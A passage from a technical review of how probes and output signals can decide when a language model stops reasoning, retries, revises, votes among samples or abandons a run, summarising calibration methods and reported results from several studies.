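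The model writes each provisional answer in a copy of its reasoning so far, so the original reasoning continues undisturbed. One run therefore shows the outcome of stopping at each point and of continuing to the end. These outcomes share the same text up to the stopping point, unlike the separate runs that researchers compared for warnings and rollbacks, so if the answer is wrong when the model stops but right when it continues, stopping caused the error.

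An older kind of early exit happens within a single prediction. A small classifier attached to an intermediate layer checks whether the network is already confident, and if so, the network skips its remaining layers. In a language model, this skips layers for individual tokens but does not skip whole tokens. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) describes it as conceptually the same problem as stopping a chain of reasoning, and adapts its method from it. The effect of exiting at an early layer is harder to measure, because if it changes one token, everything the model writes afterwards may change too, so a comparison needs a second run.

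### Lost questions and the fall in accuracy

Dong and colleagues call a question lost if the model answers it correctly with full reasoning but not when stopped early. A stopping rule's lost-correct risk is the share of all questions that it loses.

The lost-correct risk limits how far accuracy can fall. It is the second term in the previous section's formula for the change in the success rate, p·r − (1 − p)·d. The first term, here the share of questions that only the early exit gets right, can't be negative, so accuracy can't fall by more than the lost-correct risk, and it often falls by less. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, one of the rules described below lost correct answers on 3.1% of the questions but lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points, because on about 1% of the questions the early answer was right and the model would have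 abandoned it if it had kept reasoning.

The same limit on this risk allows a higher disruption rate on harder tasks. Qwen3-32B gets 97% of GSM8K right, so a limit of 5% of all questions allows early exit to turn about 5% of its right answers into wrong ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gets 63% right, so the same limit allows about 8%.

### Which label to train on

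Most of the probes described so far predict whether the current answer is correct, which is usually the wrong target for early exit. Suppose a model gives a wrong provisional answer after 500 tokens and would still be wrong after 3,000. A rule trained to recognise correct answers gives this question a low score at every checkpoint, so the model generates another 2,500 tokens with no gain in accuracy.

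Dong and colleagues instead train their rule to predict whether stopping now would miss a correct answer that full reasoning would reach. They label a point "safe to stop" if the provisional answer is right or if full reasoning also gives a wrong answer. This label differs from the correctness label only when both answers are wrong. It needs no additional experiment because one run contains both answers.

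Training the same classifier on the correctness label instead of the other label reduced token savings by 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points on free-form mathematics with two Qwen3 models, and by 0.7 to 16.3 points on MMLU-Pro with four models. The correctness label did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

A system that uses the safe-to-stop label can't also use the resulting score to tell people how much to trust an answer, because a high score may mean either that the answer is right or that it is wrong and more reasoning wouldn't correct it.

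### How many losses a calibration set allows

Dong and colleagues choose the rule's threshold with Learn-then-Test, a general statistical procedure for keeping a risk below a target. The operator collects questions with known answers, lets the model reason to the end on each, records its provisional answers, and counts how many correct answers each candidate threshold would have lost by stopping early.

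Suppose there are 500 calibration questions and the operator wants to lose at most 5% of questions in use. A threshold with a true risk of exactly 5% would lose 25 of the 500 on average, but it might lose fewer by luck. The test therefore asks for a count so low that a threshold with a risk of 5% would rarely produce it. The chance that such a threshold loses at most k questions is the binomial probability

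P(at most k losses) = Σ C(500, i) · 0.05^i · 0.95^(500 − i), summed over i from 0 to k

where C(500, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from 500. For k = 16 this is 3.4%, and for k = 17 it is 5.6%. At a confidence level of 95%, a threshold passes with up to 16 losses and fails with 17. So it has to lose no more than 3.2% of the calibration questions to support a claim of 5%.

Small calibration sets need even more margin. At a 5% loss rate, the chance of no losses among n questions is 0.95^n, which falls below 5% only when n reaches 59. So with 50 calibration questions, no threshold can pass, even one with no losses.

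Testing a hundred thresholds on the same questions would give unsafe ones many chances to pass by luck. Learn-then-Test avoids this by starting with the threshold that stops reasoning latest, moving toward the one that stops it earliest, and ending the tests at the first failure. An unsafe threshold can pass only if the first unsafe one in this order passes, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. With 95% confidence, every threshold that passed has a true risk of 5% or less, and the operator can use the one that saves the most computation. If none of them shortens the reasoning, the model reasons to the end.

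The guarantee assumes that the calibration questions and the questions in use are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the model generates text the same way for both. It limits the average loss over many questions, but not the loss on any single answer.

### A learned rule against one fixed budget

Researchers usually compare early exit with letting the model finish. Dong and colleagues also compare it with a simpler method, a fixed budget that stops the model's reasoning after the same number of tokens on every question and returns the answer the model gives at that point. The fixed budget uses no signal from the model. They chose its length using the same test and 5% target that they used for the learned rule.

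The learned rule prompts the model for a provisional answer at up to 14 checkpoints between 0 and 12,288 tokens. A logistic regression combines eight features, including the number of tokens so far, the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the answer's agreement with earlier ones, and how often words such as "wait" occur in the reasoning. The features come only from the model's outputs, not its activations.

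The experiment covered Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and two smaller models trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems), AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics), MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. The table shows the percentage of tokens saved by the fixed budget, then by the learned rule, averaged over 50 random splits of the questions into calibration and test sets.

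| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1 / 45.7 | 33.6 / 50.6 | 16.5 / 8.2 | 1.3 / 0.0 |
| MATH-500 | 13.7 / 25.2 | 18.3 / 28.7 | 22.9 / 18.8 | 21.2 / 14.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 / 26.0 | 33.4 / 19.2 | 24.2 / 19.8 | 30.2 / 23.9 |
| AQuA | 18.7 / 29.1 | – | – | – |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0 / 11.0 | 4.7 / 19.2 | – | – |

On average, the learned rule saved 22.7% of the tokens and the fixed budget saved 20.5%. A fixed budget would therefore have achieved most of the saving that makes the learned rule look useful almost everywhere when compared with full reasoning. The learned rule was clearly better for the Qwen3 models on GSM8K and MATH-500, though it lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points. Rules based on a single signal did worse. Dong and colleagues combined four such signals, including the model's confidence in its answer and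 the agreement between successive answers, and the combination saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 cases. If a signal is sometimes high for a wrong answer, its threshold must be very cautious to stay within 5%, so the rule rarely stops the reasoning early.

The fixed budget does well on MMLU-Pro because the models fail 18 to 41% of its questions. Stopping early on these questions can't lose a correct answer, and the budget cuts short every one that exceeds it. The models also fail many GPQA-Diamond questions, but they reach some of their correct answers very late. For one in ten of the questions that the Qwen3 models eventually get right, the answer settles only after about 5,800 to 7,500 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 3,100 on MMLU-Pro. A fixed budget has to be long enough for these late answers, whereas the learned rule can stop sooner on other questions.

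Some differences in the table are unreliable. When Dong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reason through MMLU-Pro two more times, the learned rule ranged from 5.2 points behind the budget to 3.4 points ahead of it. The two GSM8K results for the R1 models also depend on what counts as the full answer. These models end their reasoning after fewer than 200 tokens and work out much of the problem in the response that follows, which a forced answer cuts off. If the normal response is used as the reference, the learned rule is ahead in both cases.

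The better method also depends on the risk the operator accepts. In 8 of the 15 combinations, it changed at least once as the target rose from 5% to 20%. It can also depend on who runs the model. An operator who runs it can keep the processed text in memory, so provisional answers take little extra computation. An outside service may charge for the whole text again with each provisional answer. If each resent token costs a quarter as much as a generated one, the learned rule's saving for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K drops from 50.6% to zero, while the budget still saves 23.6%.

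Dong and colleagues therefore recommend testing both methods on the operator's own calibration questions and using whichever passing rule saves the most. This saved 23.7% on average, slightly more than always using either method alone. For Qwen3-32B on GPQA-Diamond, it saved only 7.6%, while the learned rule alone would have saved 19.2%. Only 99 calibration questions were available there, and testing two methods required a stricter standard for each.

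Retraining the model can sometimes save more tokens. AdaptThink-7B, a version of R1-Qwen-7B that learned to skip reasoning on easy questions, used 36% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 56% fewer on MATH-500 without losing accuracy. But on MMLU-Pro it lost 9.5% of the questions, nearly twice the limit that Dong and colleagues set for the stopping rules.

### Reading the activations instead

Dong and colleagues also tested a probe-based stopping rule. At each checkpoint, a logistic regression used Qwen3-8B's residual stream at the last token to predict whether stopping was safe. The system prompted the model for a provisional answer only after the rule triggered a stop.

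| Benchmark | Fixed budget | Learned rule | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 13.7% | 25.2% | 14.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1% | 26.0% | 18.9% |

The probe stayed within the risk limit, losing 2.2% and 3.3% of the questions. But it saved no more than the fixed budget on MATH-500, within the margin of error, and probably less on MMLU-Pro. Its AUROC on the training questions was only 0.69 and 0.73. This may be because it read the activations at fixed token counts, regardless of where the model was in its reasoning. Zhang and colleagues' best probes did much better, and they read the activations at the end of passages that contained an intermediate answer.

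The probe has an advantage when getting provisional answers adds a lot of overhead. If resending the text is counted as a quarter of generating it, the probe saves 9.5% on MATH-500, compared with 7.1% for the fixed budget and nothing for the learned rule. But the one-quarter figure is an assumption. In an actual serving system, processing the text again added only 2 to 4% to the learned rule's time per token, so an operator who can read the activations would seldom face that much overhead.

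Other evidence is more favorable to probes. Wang and colleagues used Zhang and colleagues' method to train a probe for the same model on AIME problems. Their procedure tries several signals and selects the one that wastes the least reasoning within the risk limit. It consistently selected the probe. Activations can therefore provide a useful stopping signal on familiar mathematics, but neither study shows that this advantage extends to other kinds of questions.

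### The same rule on a different task

To see what happens when the guarantee's main assumption fails, Dong and colleagues applied rules that had passed the test on one benchmark, unchanged, to another. This gave 44 pairs of benchmarks across the four models. A rule's average risk never exceeded 3.6% on the benchmark where it had passed. On the other benchmark, the fixed budget and the learned rule each exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of the 44 pairs. At worst, the fixed budget lost 50.8% of the questions and the learned rule lost 45.0%.

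Most of the failures occurred when a rule moved from a task with short reasoning to one with long reasoning. In the 22 such pairs, the fixed budget broke the limit 17 times and the learned rule 16 times. With Qwen3-8B, the budget lost 22.6% of the questions when moved from GSM8K to MATH-500, and the learned rule lost 21.6%. In the opposite direction, the rules rarely broke the limit but missed much of the possible saving. The budget saved 6.7% on average, while one chosen for the new task would have saved 24.3%.

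The learned rule looks at each question separately, so one might expect it to adapt. Yet it broke the limit as often as a cut-off that ignores the question altogether. (A later section covers why signals change their meaning in this way.)

Dong and colleagues recalibrated by repeating the test on questions from the new benchmark, without changing the learned rule's classifier. The average risk then fell below 5% in all 44 pairs. Recalibration requires at least 59 labelled questions from the new task for one method, or 72 for a choice between two.

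An operator also has to notice when recalibration is needed. The system's answers in deployment don't reveal this, because once the model has been stopped, nobody knows whether it would have gone on to reach a correct answer. Dong and colleagues suggest letting the model finish on a sample of questions with known answers and counting how many correct answers would be lost by stopping early. Moving between benchmarks is probably a larger change than most services encounter, but Dong and colleagues did not test a way to detect smaller changes.

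### Giving up on hopeless questions

The safe-to-stop label applies both when the model has the right answer and when the question is hopeless. Wang and colleagues separate these cases with two thresholds on the model's confidence. The system stops and returns the answer if confidence is above the upper threshold, and gives up if it is below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so the model needs increasing confidence to continue.

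The error for the upper threshold counts every wrong answer the system returns, including those that full reasoning would also have got wrong. The error for the lower threshold is the share of the remaining steps, including the current one, at which the model's answer would have been right. For example, if the system gives up with ten steps left and the answer would have been right at the last four, the error is 0.4.

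The measure for giving up is less strict than the lost-correct risk. If the model would have found the right answer only at the last of ten steps, giving up loses that answer but counts as an error of 0.1. Accuracy can therefore fall by five points or more even when the average of this error stays below 5%.

How much the lower threshold helps depends on the base failure rate. Wang and colleagues mixed AIME and GPQA questions so that Qwen3-8B could solve three-quarters, half or a quarter of them with its full token budget. When most questions were solvable, the upper threshold produced nearly all the savings. When half or more were unsolvable, many runs never became confident enough to reach it and used the whole budget. Adding the lower threshold then gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens, even though every question the system gave up on counted as wrong. (The same idea applies to abandoning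 agent runs, where the wasted work can be far greater.)

Wang and colleagues found less trouble with new data than Dong and colleagues did. When they chose thresholds on AIME questions and tested them on GPQA-Diamond questions, and vice versa, the measured errors stayed below the target, provided they had allowed for the small size of the calibration set. Choosing thresholds on short runs and using them on long ones caused problems, particularly for giving up. Two datasets are a much narrower test than 44 pairs, so this result is weak evidence that such thresholds work on new data without recalibration.

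### When the model has settled on an answer

A stopping rule can also ignore correctness and end the reasoning once more of it would no longer change the answer. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the model has already reached its final answer, right or wrong. For the labels, they let the model finish and used another language model to find where that answer first appeared in the reasoning. The classifier is a copy of the model's last layer with a small output unit, and it makes a prediction from the activations at every token. The system stops the reasoning when most of the last ten predictions are positive.

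TERMINATOR shortened the reasoning by 14 to 55% on average across four benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. It usually balanced accuracy and length better than earlier methods. On a set of MATH-500 problems, the average time per question for Qwen3-8B fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds, including the time the classifier takes. Unlike the rules of Dong and colleagues, TERMINATOR does not guarantee a limit on how many correct answers are lost by stopping early.

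On new kinds of task, the classifier often stopped the reasoning later and saved fewer tokens. Nagle and colleagues trained separate versions on a single dataset each and tested them on the others. The version trained only on programming left the reasoning on GPQA at 96% of its original length, though accuracy there was higher than with the version trained on science questions. When a classifier fails to recognise the final answer, the model continues reasoning, which uses more tokens but doesn't lose correct answers. This failure is safer than the large losses Dong and colleagues found when they applied rules from short tasks to long ones, but the design doesn't ensure that the classifier will always fail this way.

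In *Prune to Probe*, Qi and Jiang (2026) briefly disturb a model to test whether it has settled on an answer. Once the model has stated an answer, their system sets a small group of activations in the last eight layers to zero. They chose these activations because removing them made the model more inclined to stop after an answer. The system also removes random groups of the same size for comparison. If the chosen group has a much stronger effect than the random ones, and the random ones have little effect, the system accepts the answer. Multiple-choice answers must also pass several further checks. If the system doesn't accept the answer, the model resumes from its undisturbed state, so the disturbance doesn't affect the text it goes on to write.

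The method caused no observed harm but saved few reasoning tokens. On 512 runs of mathematics problems, it cut tokens by 2.6%, made no right answers wrong and corrected six wrong ones. On 2,048 runs of MMLU-Pro questions, it cut tokens by 1.1%, again made no right answers wrong and corrected five. But only 114 of the MMLU-Pro runs it stopped would otherwise have ended correctly, so the true rate of harm in such runs could still be as high as 2.6%.

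Of the 190 answers that the system accepted early on MMLU-Pro, 71 were wrong. Most would have stayed wrong if the model had continued, so accepting them early seldom lowered accuracy. But the strength of the model's response to the disturbance predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.502, no better than guessing. Qi and Jiang conclude that this signal measures how settled the model's decision is, and that people should not use it to check whether an answer is right.

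## Retrying and choosing among several answers

Unlike early exit, which keeps an answer the model already has, a retry replaces the answer, so it can correct a wrong one or spoil a right one. Retrying raises accuracy only if, among the cases the trigger flags, second attempts are right more often than first attempts. A probe's AUROC can't show whether this is true, because it is calculated only from first attempts.

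### When a second attempt is worth making

Suppose a model gets half of 100 questions right, and a probe flags 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If the model retries every flagged question, it retries 40 it got wrong and 10 it got right. The effect of retrying these 50 questions depends on why the model got the 40 wrong.

| The model's ability | Second attempt | Right before | Right after | Change |
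|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even chance on every question | Fresh answer | 10 | 25 | +15 |
| 50 questions always right, 50 always wrong | Fresh answer | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 questions always right, 50 always wrong | Revision that fixes 4 wrong answers and spoils 5 right ones | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The probe is equally accurate in every row. In the first row the errors were due to chance, and in the second the model repeats them. In the third, the prompt includes the model's old answer and a request to reconsider, which makes the model abandon some right answers. The model's accuracy falls even though four-fifths of the flagged answers were wrong.

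A probe that reads the activations before the model answers can only estimate how hard the question is for the model. If the model generates a second answer the same way as the first, both have the same chance of being right, so a retry triggered by this probe gains nothing on average, however high the probe's AUROC. A useful trigger has to detect that a particular answer is less likely to be right than the model's average answer to the same question.

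*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) measures a probe's AUROC both across questions, where the probe can score well by detecting which questions are hard, and within a question, where it has to rank right answers above wrong ones. In the models studied, activations from early in the reasoning added little predictive value across questions once the baseline included question difficulty, but they still separated right from wrong answers within a question.

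### Errors that come back

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often a model repeats its mistakes. For each question that a model got wrong at temperature 0, they sampled 15 more answers. If all 15 meant the same as the wrong answer, they called the error self-consistent. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Retrying would seldom correct the self-consistent errors.

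Probes also detect self-consistent errors less well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 across four models and two datasets, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 for other errors. This is a problem for catching every wrong answer, but it matters less for retrying, because a retry would rarely fix the errors that the probe tends to miss.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found something similar in reasoning models. They took wrong solutions that Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gave to hard mathematics problems, and sampled 4 to 16 continuations from successive points in each. In the largest group of solutions, the model almost never reached a right answer from any point, including the start. In the next largest, the solution was recoverable until a single step spoiled it. The smallest group were near misses,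 which stayed recoverable to the end.

For the 8B model, a correctness probe with a cut-off of 0.5 flagged 53% of the near misses, which another attempt could fix, but only about 19% of the other failures. This pattern depends on how the probe is trained. A second probe, trained on how often the continuations succeeded, gave the spoiled solutions worse scores than the near misses. Someone who wants a retry trigger could probably train a probe for that purpose instead of using a general correctness probe.

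### Asking the model to revise its answer

Huang and colleagues, among others, found in 2023 and 2024 that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Later researchers tested whether they could use a probe to choose which answers to revise.

Piotrowski and colleagues used their verifier, LiLaVe, to choose which answers Llama 3.1 8B should revise. LiLaVe uses decision trees to score the activations in five layers at the last 16 tokens of a solution, and averages the scores. Its AUROC on five sets of mathematics problems was between 0.78 and 0.93, comparable to verifiers that are themselves 8-billion-parameter language models. When Llama revised every answer, its accuracy fell by 15 to 30 percentage points. When it revised only the answers with low scores, its accuracy rose clearly on linear equations and on a harder version of school problems, and slightly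 on two other datasets.

The best threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 depending on the dataset. Piotrowski and colleagues appear to have picked it using the same results they report. The options included a threshold of zero, which means never revising, so the best one could not do worse than the plain model on those results. The gains on new questions may be smaller.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested several ways of using one probe and found almost no benefit. They gave 100 problems from MATH-500 to nine models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, which had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and included one reasoning model. They then trained the probe, a logistic regression, on the activations at the last token of each solution. Its cross-validated AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.98.

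The interventions used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. On 200 other problems, the 3B model's probe scored 0.956 and the 7B model's scored 0.737. For the 3B model, agreement among five sampled answers scored 0.823 and the model's stated confidence scored 0.674. The 3B probe scored only 0.800 on a smaller set of 89 solutions, so 0.956 may overstate its performance. The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, when they reconsidered their answers.

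| Strategy | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 60 | 70 |
| Retry every answer | 57 | 67 |
| Two attempts, probe chooses | 60 | 70 |
| Retry only the answers that are wrong | 61 | 71 |

Yuan and colleagues describe a retry that the probe triggers, but their table labels the row with the three-point loss "always retry", so it probably doesn't measure the probe as a trigger. The last row is more informative. It shows an oracle trigger, which fires on every wrong answer and on no right one. Even so, the 3B model corrected only about one in 40 of its errors and the 7B model one in 30. If the revisions were the same in both experiments, retrying everything spoiled about four right answers for each error it fixed. A good probe could prevent that damage, but no probe could gain more than one point, because the models could hardly ever correct their mistakes. (One point may be only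 one or two problems.)

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026), models that take images as input counted objects and revised their answers when a trigger fired. A probe-based trigger raised accuracy on all four datasets, by up to 16.2 points. A trigger based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible outputs, lowered accuracy on two of them. The paper argues that the right count is often present in the activations even when the model gives a wrong one. If so, these errors are easier to correct than a failed mathematical argument.

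### Going back to an earlier step

A system can also discard part of the work and generate it again. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems of two to four steps and replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large. A linear probe detected the planted error with an AUROC above 0.98, but it performed at chance level (0.47 to 0.53) when predicting whether the error would turn a right final answer into a wrong one.

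Goel and colleagues compared three policies for what to do when the probe fires:

- Reprompting adds an instruction to recheck the work and requires no extra generation.
- Replacing the prior step makes the model generate the previous step again and continue from the new version, at the cost of one extra generation per alarm.
- Branch-and-pick samples several candidates for the current step at different temperatures and keeps the one with the lowest error score from the probe. With four candidates it needs four extra generations per alarm, and it raised the cost of running the model about tenfold.

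They break down the results for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 problems by type of error. The totals are:

| Policy | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | 0 | 0 | 0.0 points |
| Replace the prior step | 21 | 16 | +7.7 points |
| Branch-and-pick | 4 | 1 | +4.6 points |

According to the paper's abstract, reprompting breaks about as many answers as it rescues, but with this model it changed no outcomes. Goel and colleagues prefer branch-and-pick because it breaks few answers. On Llama-3.1-8B it rescued four and broke none. Replacing the prior step gained more in total on Qwen, mainly because it worked well on answers with the wrong unit, rescuing seven and breaking one. On problems where the planted error confused a percentage with its complement, it rescued two and broke four.

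These counts are small. If an intervention changed answers at random, with rescues and breaks equally likely, it would do at least as well as 21 rescues to 16 breaks about a quarter of the time, and at least as well as 4 to 1 about a fifth of the time. All 65 problems contained a planted error, so the experiment does not measure what the policies do after a false alarm on clean work.

Replacing the prior step removed what the probe detects. The probe fired on 96 to 100% of the problems with planted errors before the replacement and on 32 to 39% afterwards, but accuracy rose far less than that change would suggest. So an operator can't use a drop in how often the probe fires as evidence that the answers are getting better.

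When nobody has planted the error, the system also has to work out how far back to go. Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes could find the step where a solution went wrong. This step usually came late, so they compared the probes with a rule that guesses a late step from the solution's length alone. For the 4B model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, a different probe did worse than the rule in all five runs. In the agents that Vasudev and colleagues tested, rollbacks always undid only the last action, which is not enough if the mistake came earlier.

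### Letting the probe choose among several answers

The third design samples several answers and returns the one with the best probe score, a method called best-of-N. It doesn't ask the model to correct anything, and a right answer is often among the samples. The simplest alternative is a majority vote, which returns the most frequent answer and needs no probe. Yuan and colleagues compared the two on their Qwen models, with accuracy in per cent:

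| Model | Samples | Random choice | Probe | Majority vote | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 59 | 58 | 63 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8 | 60 | 63 | 67 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12 | 56 | 62 | 75 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 70 | 73 | 76 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12 | 72 | 70 | 75 | 91 |

The probe beat random choice by less than two points on average, and it never beat the vote.

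The probe has an AUROC of 0.956 but chooses badly, probably because it ranks answers to different questions better than answers to the same question. Yuan and colleagues also compared its scores on 18 problems for which the 3B model had produced both right and wrong solutions. The wrong solutions had higher error scores, but only by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores follow normal distributions, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. Much of the probe's success therefore seems to come from detecting hard problems, which does not help in choosing among answers to the same problem.

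Other probes do somewhat better but rarely beat the vote by much. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B answered factual questions 32 times each. On TriviaQA, choosing by probe score was 77.8% accurate and the vote 77.1%, while choosing perfectly among the 32 answers would have given 87.9%. On NQ-open, a set of questions from web searches, the probe was less accurate than the vote, at 45.8% compared with 49.2%. In *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026), picking the single highest-scoring of 128 solutions was more than ten points worse than a vote weighted by the scores.

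Piotrowski and colleagues found the same pattern with up to 16 samples. Best-of-N fell behind plain voting as the number of samples grew, and weighted voting did best on all four datasets. They suggest that with more samples, at least one wrong answer is more likely to get a very high score. In a weighted vote, such an answer can still lose to several right answers that agree. Weighted voting's advantage over plain voting was largest on competition mathematics, while on school problems it was slight and shrank with more samples.

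A verifier can help most when most of the samples are wrong, because that is when a vote fails. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a verifier that does not read activations on GSM8K problems with both right and wrong samples. When most samples were right, the vote chose correctly 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. When most were wrong, the vote fell to 19.3%, while the verifier's overall result implies about 38%. Overall, the verifier gained only about one point over the vote, because its losses on the first group nearly offset its gains on the second.

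Overriding the majority answer can also lower accuracy overall. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) describes a text-based verifier for planning tasks that corrected 90 wrong majority decisions but overturned 175 right ones. The verifier picked the right plan more often than chance when the majority was wrong, but the majority was right much more often than it was wrong.

LiLaVe's most practical use may be to decide when a vote is needed. The model answers once, and the system accepts the answer if LiLaVe gives it a high score. Otherwise, the system samples more answers and takes a vote. Across a wide range of budgets, this was more accurate on linear equations and school problems than voting on every question. A false alarm mostly just leads to extra samples, because on a question the model usually gets right, the vote will usually be right too.

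### Copying activations from a right solution

Yuan and colleagues also tried to repair the computation directly, using a technique called activation patching. They took problems that a model had solved in some attempts and failed in others, recorded the activations from a correct solution, and inserted them while the model generated a new solution. One version replaced the new activations with the recorded ones, and others blended the two.

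| Change to the activations | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with those of a right solution | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, 30% from the right solution | 52% | 20% |
| Blend, 50% from the right solution | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract the probe's error direction, weaker / stronger | 65% / 61% | 47% / 47% |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that the probe detects the quality of the reasoning from activations that do not control that quality. The patching results only weakly support this. Two solutions to the same problem use different words in different places, so activations from one may not fit the text of the other, regardless of what they encode about correctness. Blending the two solutions' activations equally did more damage than fully replacing one with the other, which suggests that the blend was incoherent.

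Subtracting the error direction, a more specific test, raised the 7B model's accuracy by 14 points. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 15 problems, which would make the gain two problems. So the experiment shows that this kind of transplant ruins the output, but not whether the error signal has any causal role.

### Predicting which errors the model can correct

Ideally, a retry trigger would predict how much a second attempt would help. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, came closer to measuring this. They had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 TriviaQA questions, showed it each answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and then asked for a second answer. They used temperature 0 throughout, so the improvement in the second answers did not come from random sampling.

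Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% without any probe. The reported significance test implies that about 310 wrong answers became right and about 40 right answers became wrong. Few right answers changed because Gemma confirmed 98% of them when asked. It also confirmed 68% of its wrong answers, which limited the gain.

Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Kumaran and colleagues trained a probe to predict which changes would succeed, using the activations at the line break directly after the first answer. Its AUROC was 0.614, compared with 0.524 for the model's stated confidence and 0.475 for a combination of signals from the model's output. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.774. When the researchers gave Gemma wrong answers that it had not written, the probe reached 0.81 to 0.86. This case may be easier because the model often only has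 to give the answer it would have given anyway.

An AUROC of 0.614 is modestly better than guessing, and it applies only to wrong answers that the model went on to change, which a live system cannot identify in advance. Kumaran and colleagues also did not train the probe to predict which right answers a retry would make wrong. They propose using such activations to trigger selective self-correction but did not test this proposal. A proper test would include the right answers that the trigger flags by mistake.

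### Asking for help during the reasoning

In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) tested a probe that decides when a model should ask a question. Their system pauses a "student" model partway through a mathematics problem and has it draft several questions about its work. The probe reads the student's activations before and after each question and predicts how often the student would reach the correct answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the student sends the question with the highest prediction to a "teacher", usually a copy of the same model, and uses the reply to rewrite the current step.

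They compared asking at fixed intervals without a gate, asking when the probe allowed it, and asking when both the probe and a separate model that grades reasoning steps detected a weakness. They sorted the cases by whether the student's majority answer was right without help. The averages below are calculated from their breakdown, with changes in percentage points.

| When the student asks | Share wrong without help | Change on wrong cases | Change on right cases | Break-even share | Overall change |
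|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 21% | +6.9 | −2.3 | 25% | −0.4 |
| When the probe fires | 30% | +7.6 | −5.1 | 40% | −1.3 |
| When the probe and the grader agree | 51% | +7.4 | −7.4 | 50% | +0.2 |

Each gate raised the share of selected cases that were wrong, as a good trigger should. But the right answers it selected were also easier to spoil, so the share of wrong cases needed to break even rose almost as much. This is plausible, since a probe that detects uncertainty will flag the model's least certain right answers. The comparison is not exact, because the ungated test used only MATH-500. Some of the changes on wrong and right cases are also due to chance, because the same few runs were used to sort the cases and to set the baseline.

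Timing still mattered with a stronger teacher. When the 1.7B student asked Qwen3-14B questions at fixed intervals, the results were worse than when the student answered on its own. With the more selective gate, Qwen3-14B's help improved the results slightly.

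## Abandoning a run, withholding an answer or passing it on

Abandoning a run, withholding an answer and escalating it don't change the first model's work, so they require less of the signal than a retry does. Researchers can test an abort rule on completed runs by noting where it would have stopped each one, then counting the tokens saved and the successes lost. But an abandoned run can't succeed, so the recovery rate is zero and the success rate can't rise. Any benefit has to come from using fewer resources or from preventing the harm a failed run would do if it finished.

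### When a run is no longer worth finishing

Suppose a run will fail with probability q if it continues. A success is worth V, finishing the run will cost c, and a finished failure does harm H, perhaps because somebody has to find and remove faulty code. On average, continuing is worth

(1 − q)·V − q·H − c

Stopping is worth zero if it leaves nothing behind. Continuing is therefore worse than stopping when

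q > (V − c) / (V + H)

If V is 10, c is 1 and H is 2, the threshold is 9/12, or 0.75. A run with a 60% chance of failure is still worth 1.8 on average, so stopping it would be a mistake even though it will probably fail. Money already spent plays no part. As a run nears its end, less remains to be saved and the threshold rises, from 0.5 with a cost of 4 still to come to 0.825 with a cost of 0.1. (The give-up threshold in *Conformal Thinking* moves the other way and requires more confidence the longer a model reasons.)

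The rule requires a calibrated probability. With these values, continuing is worth 9 − 12q, where q is the true risk. If the probe reports a risk of 0.8 when the true risk is 0.6, each stopped run forgoes a gain of 1.8. If it reports 0.7 when the true risk is 0.9, each continued run loses 1.8.

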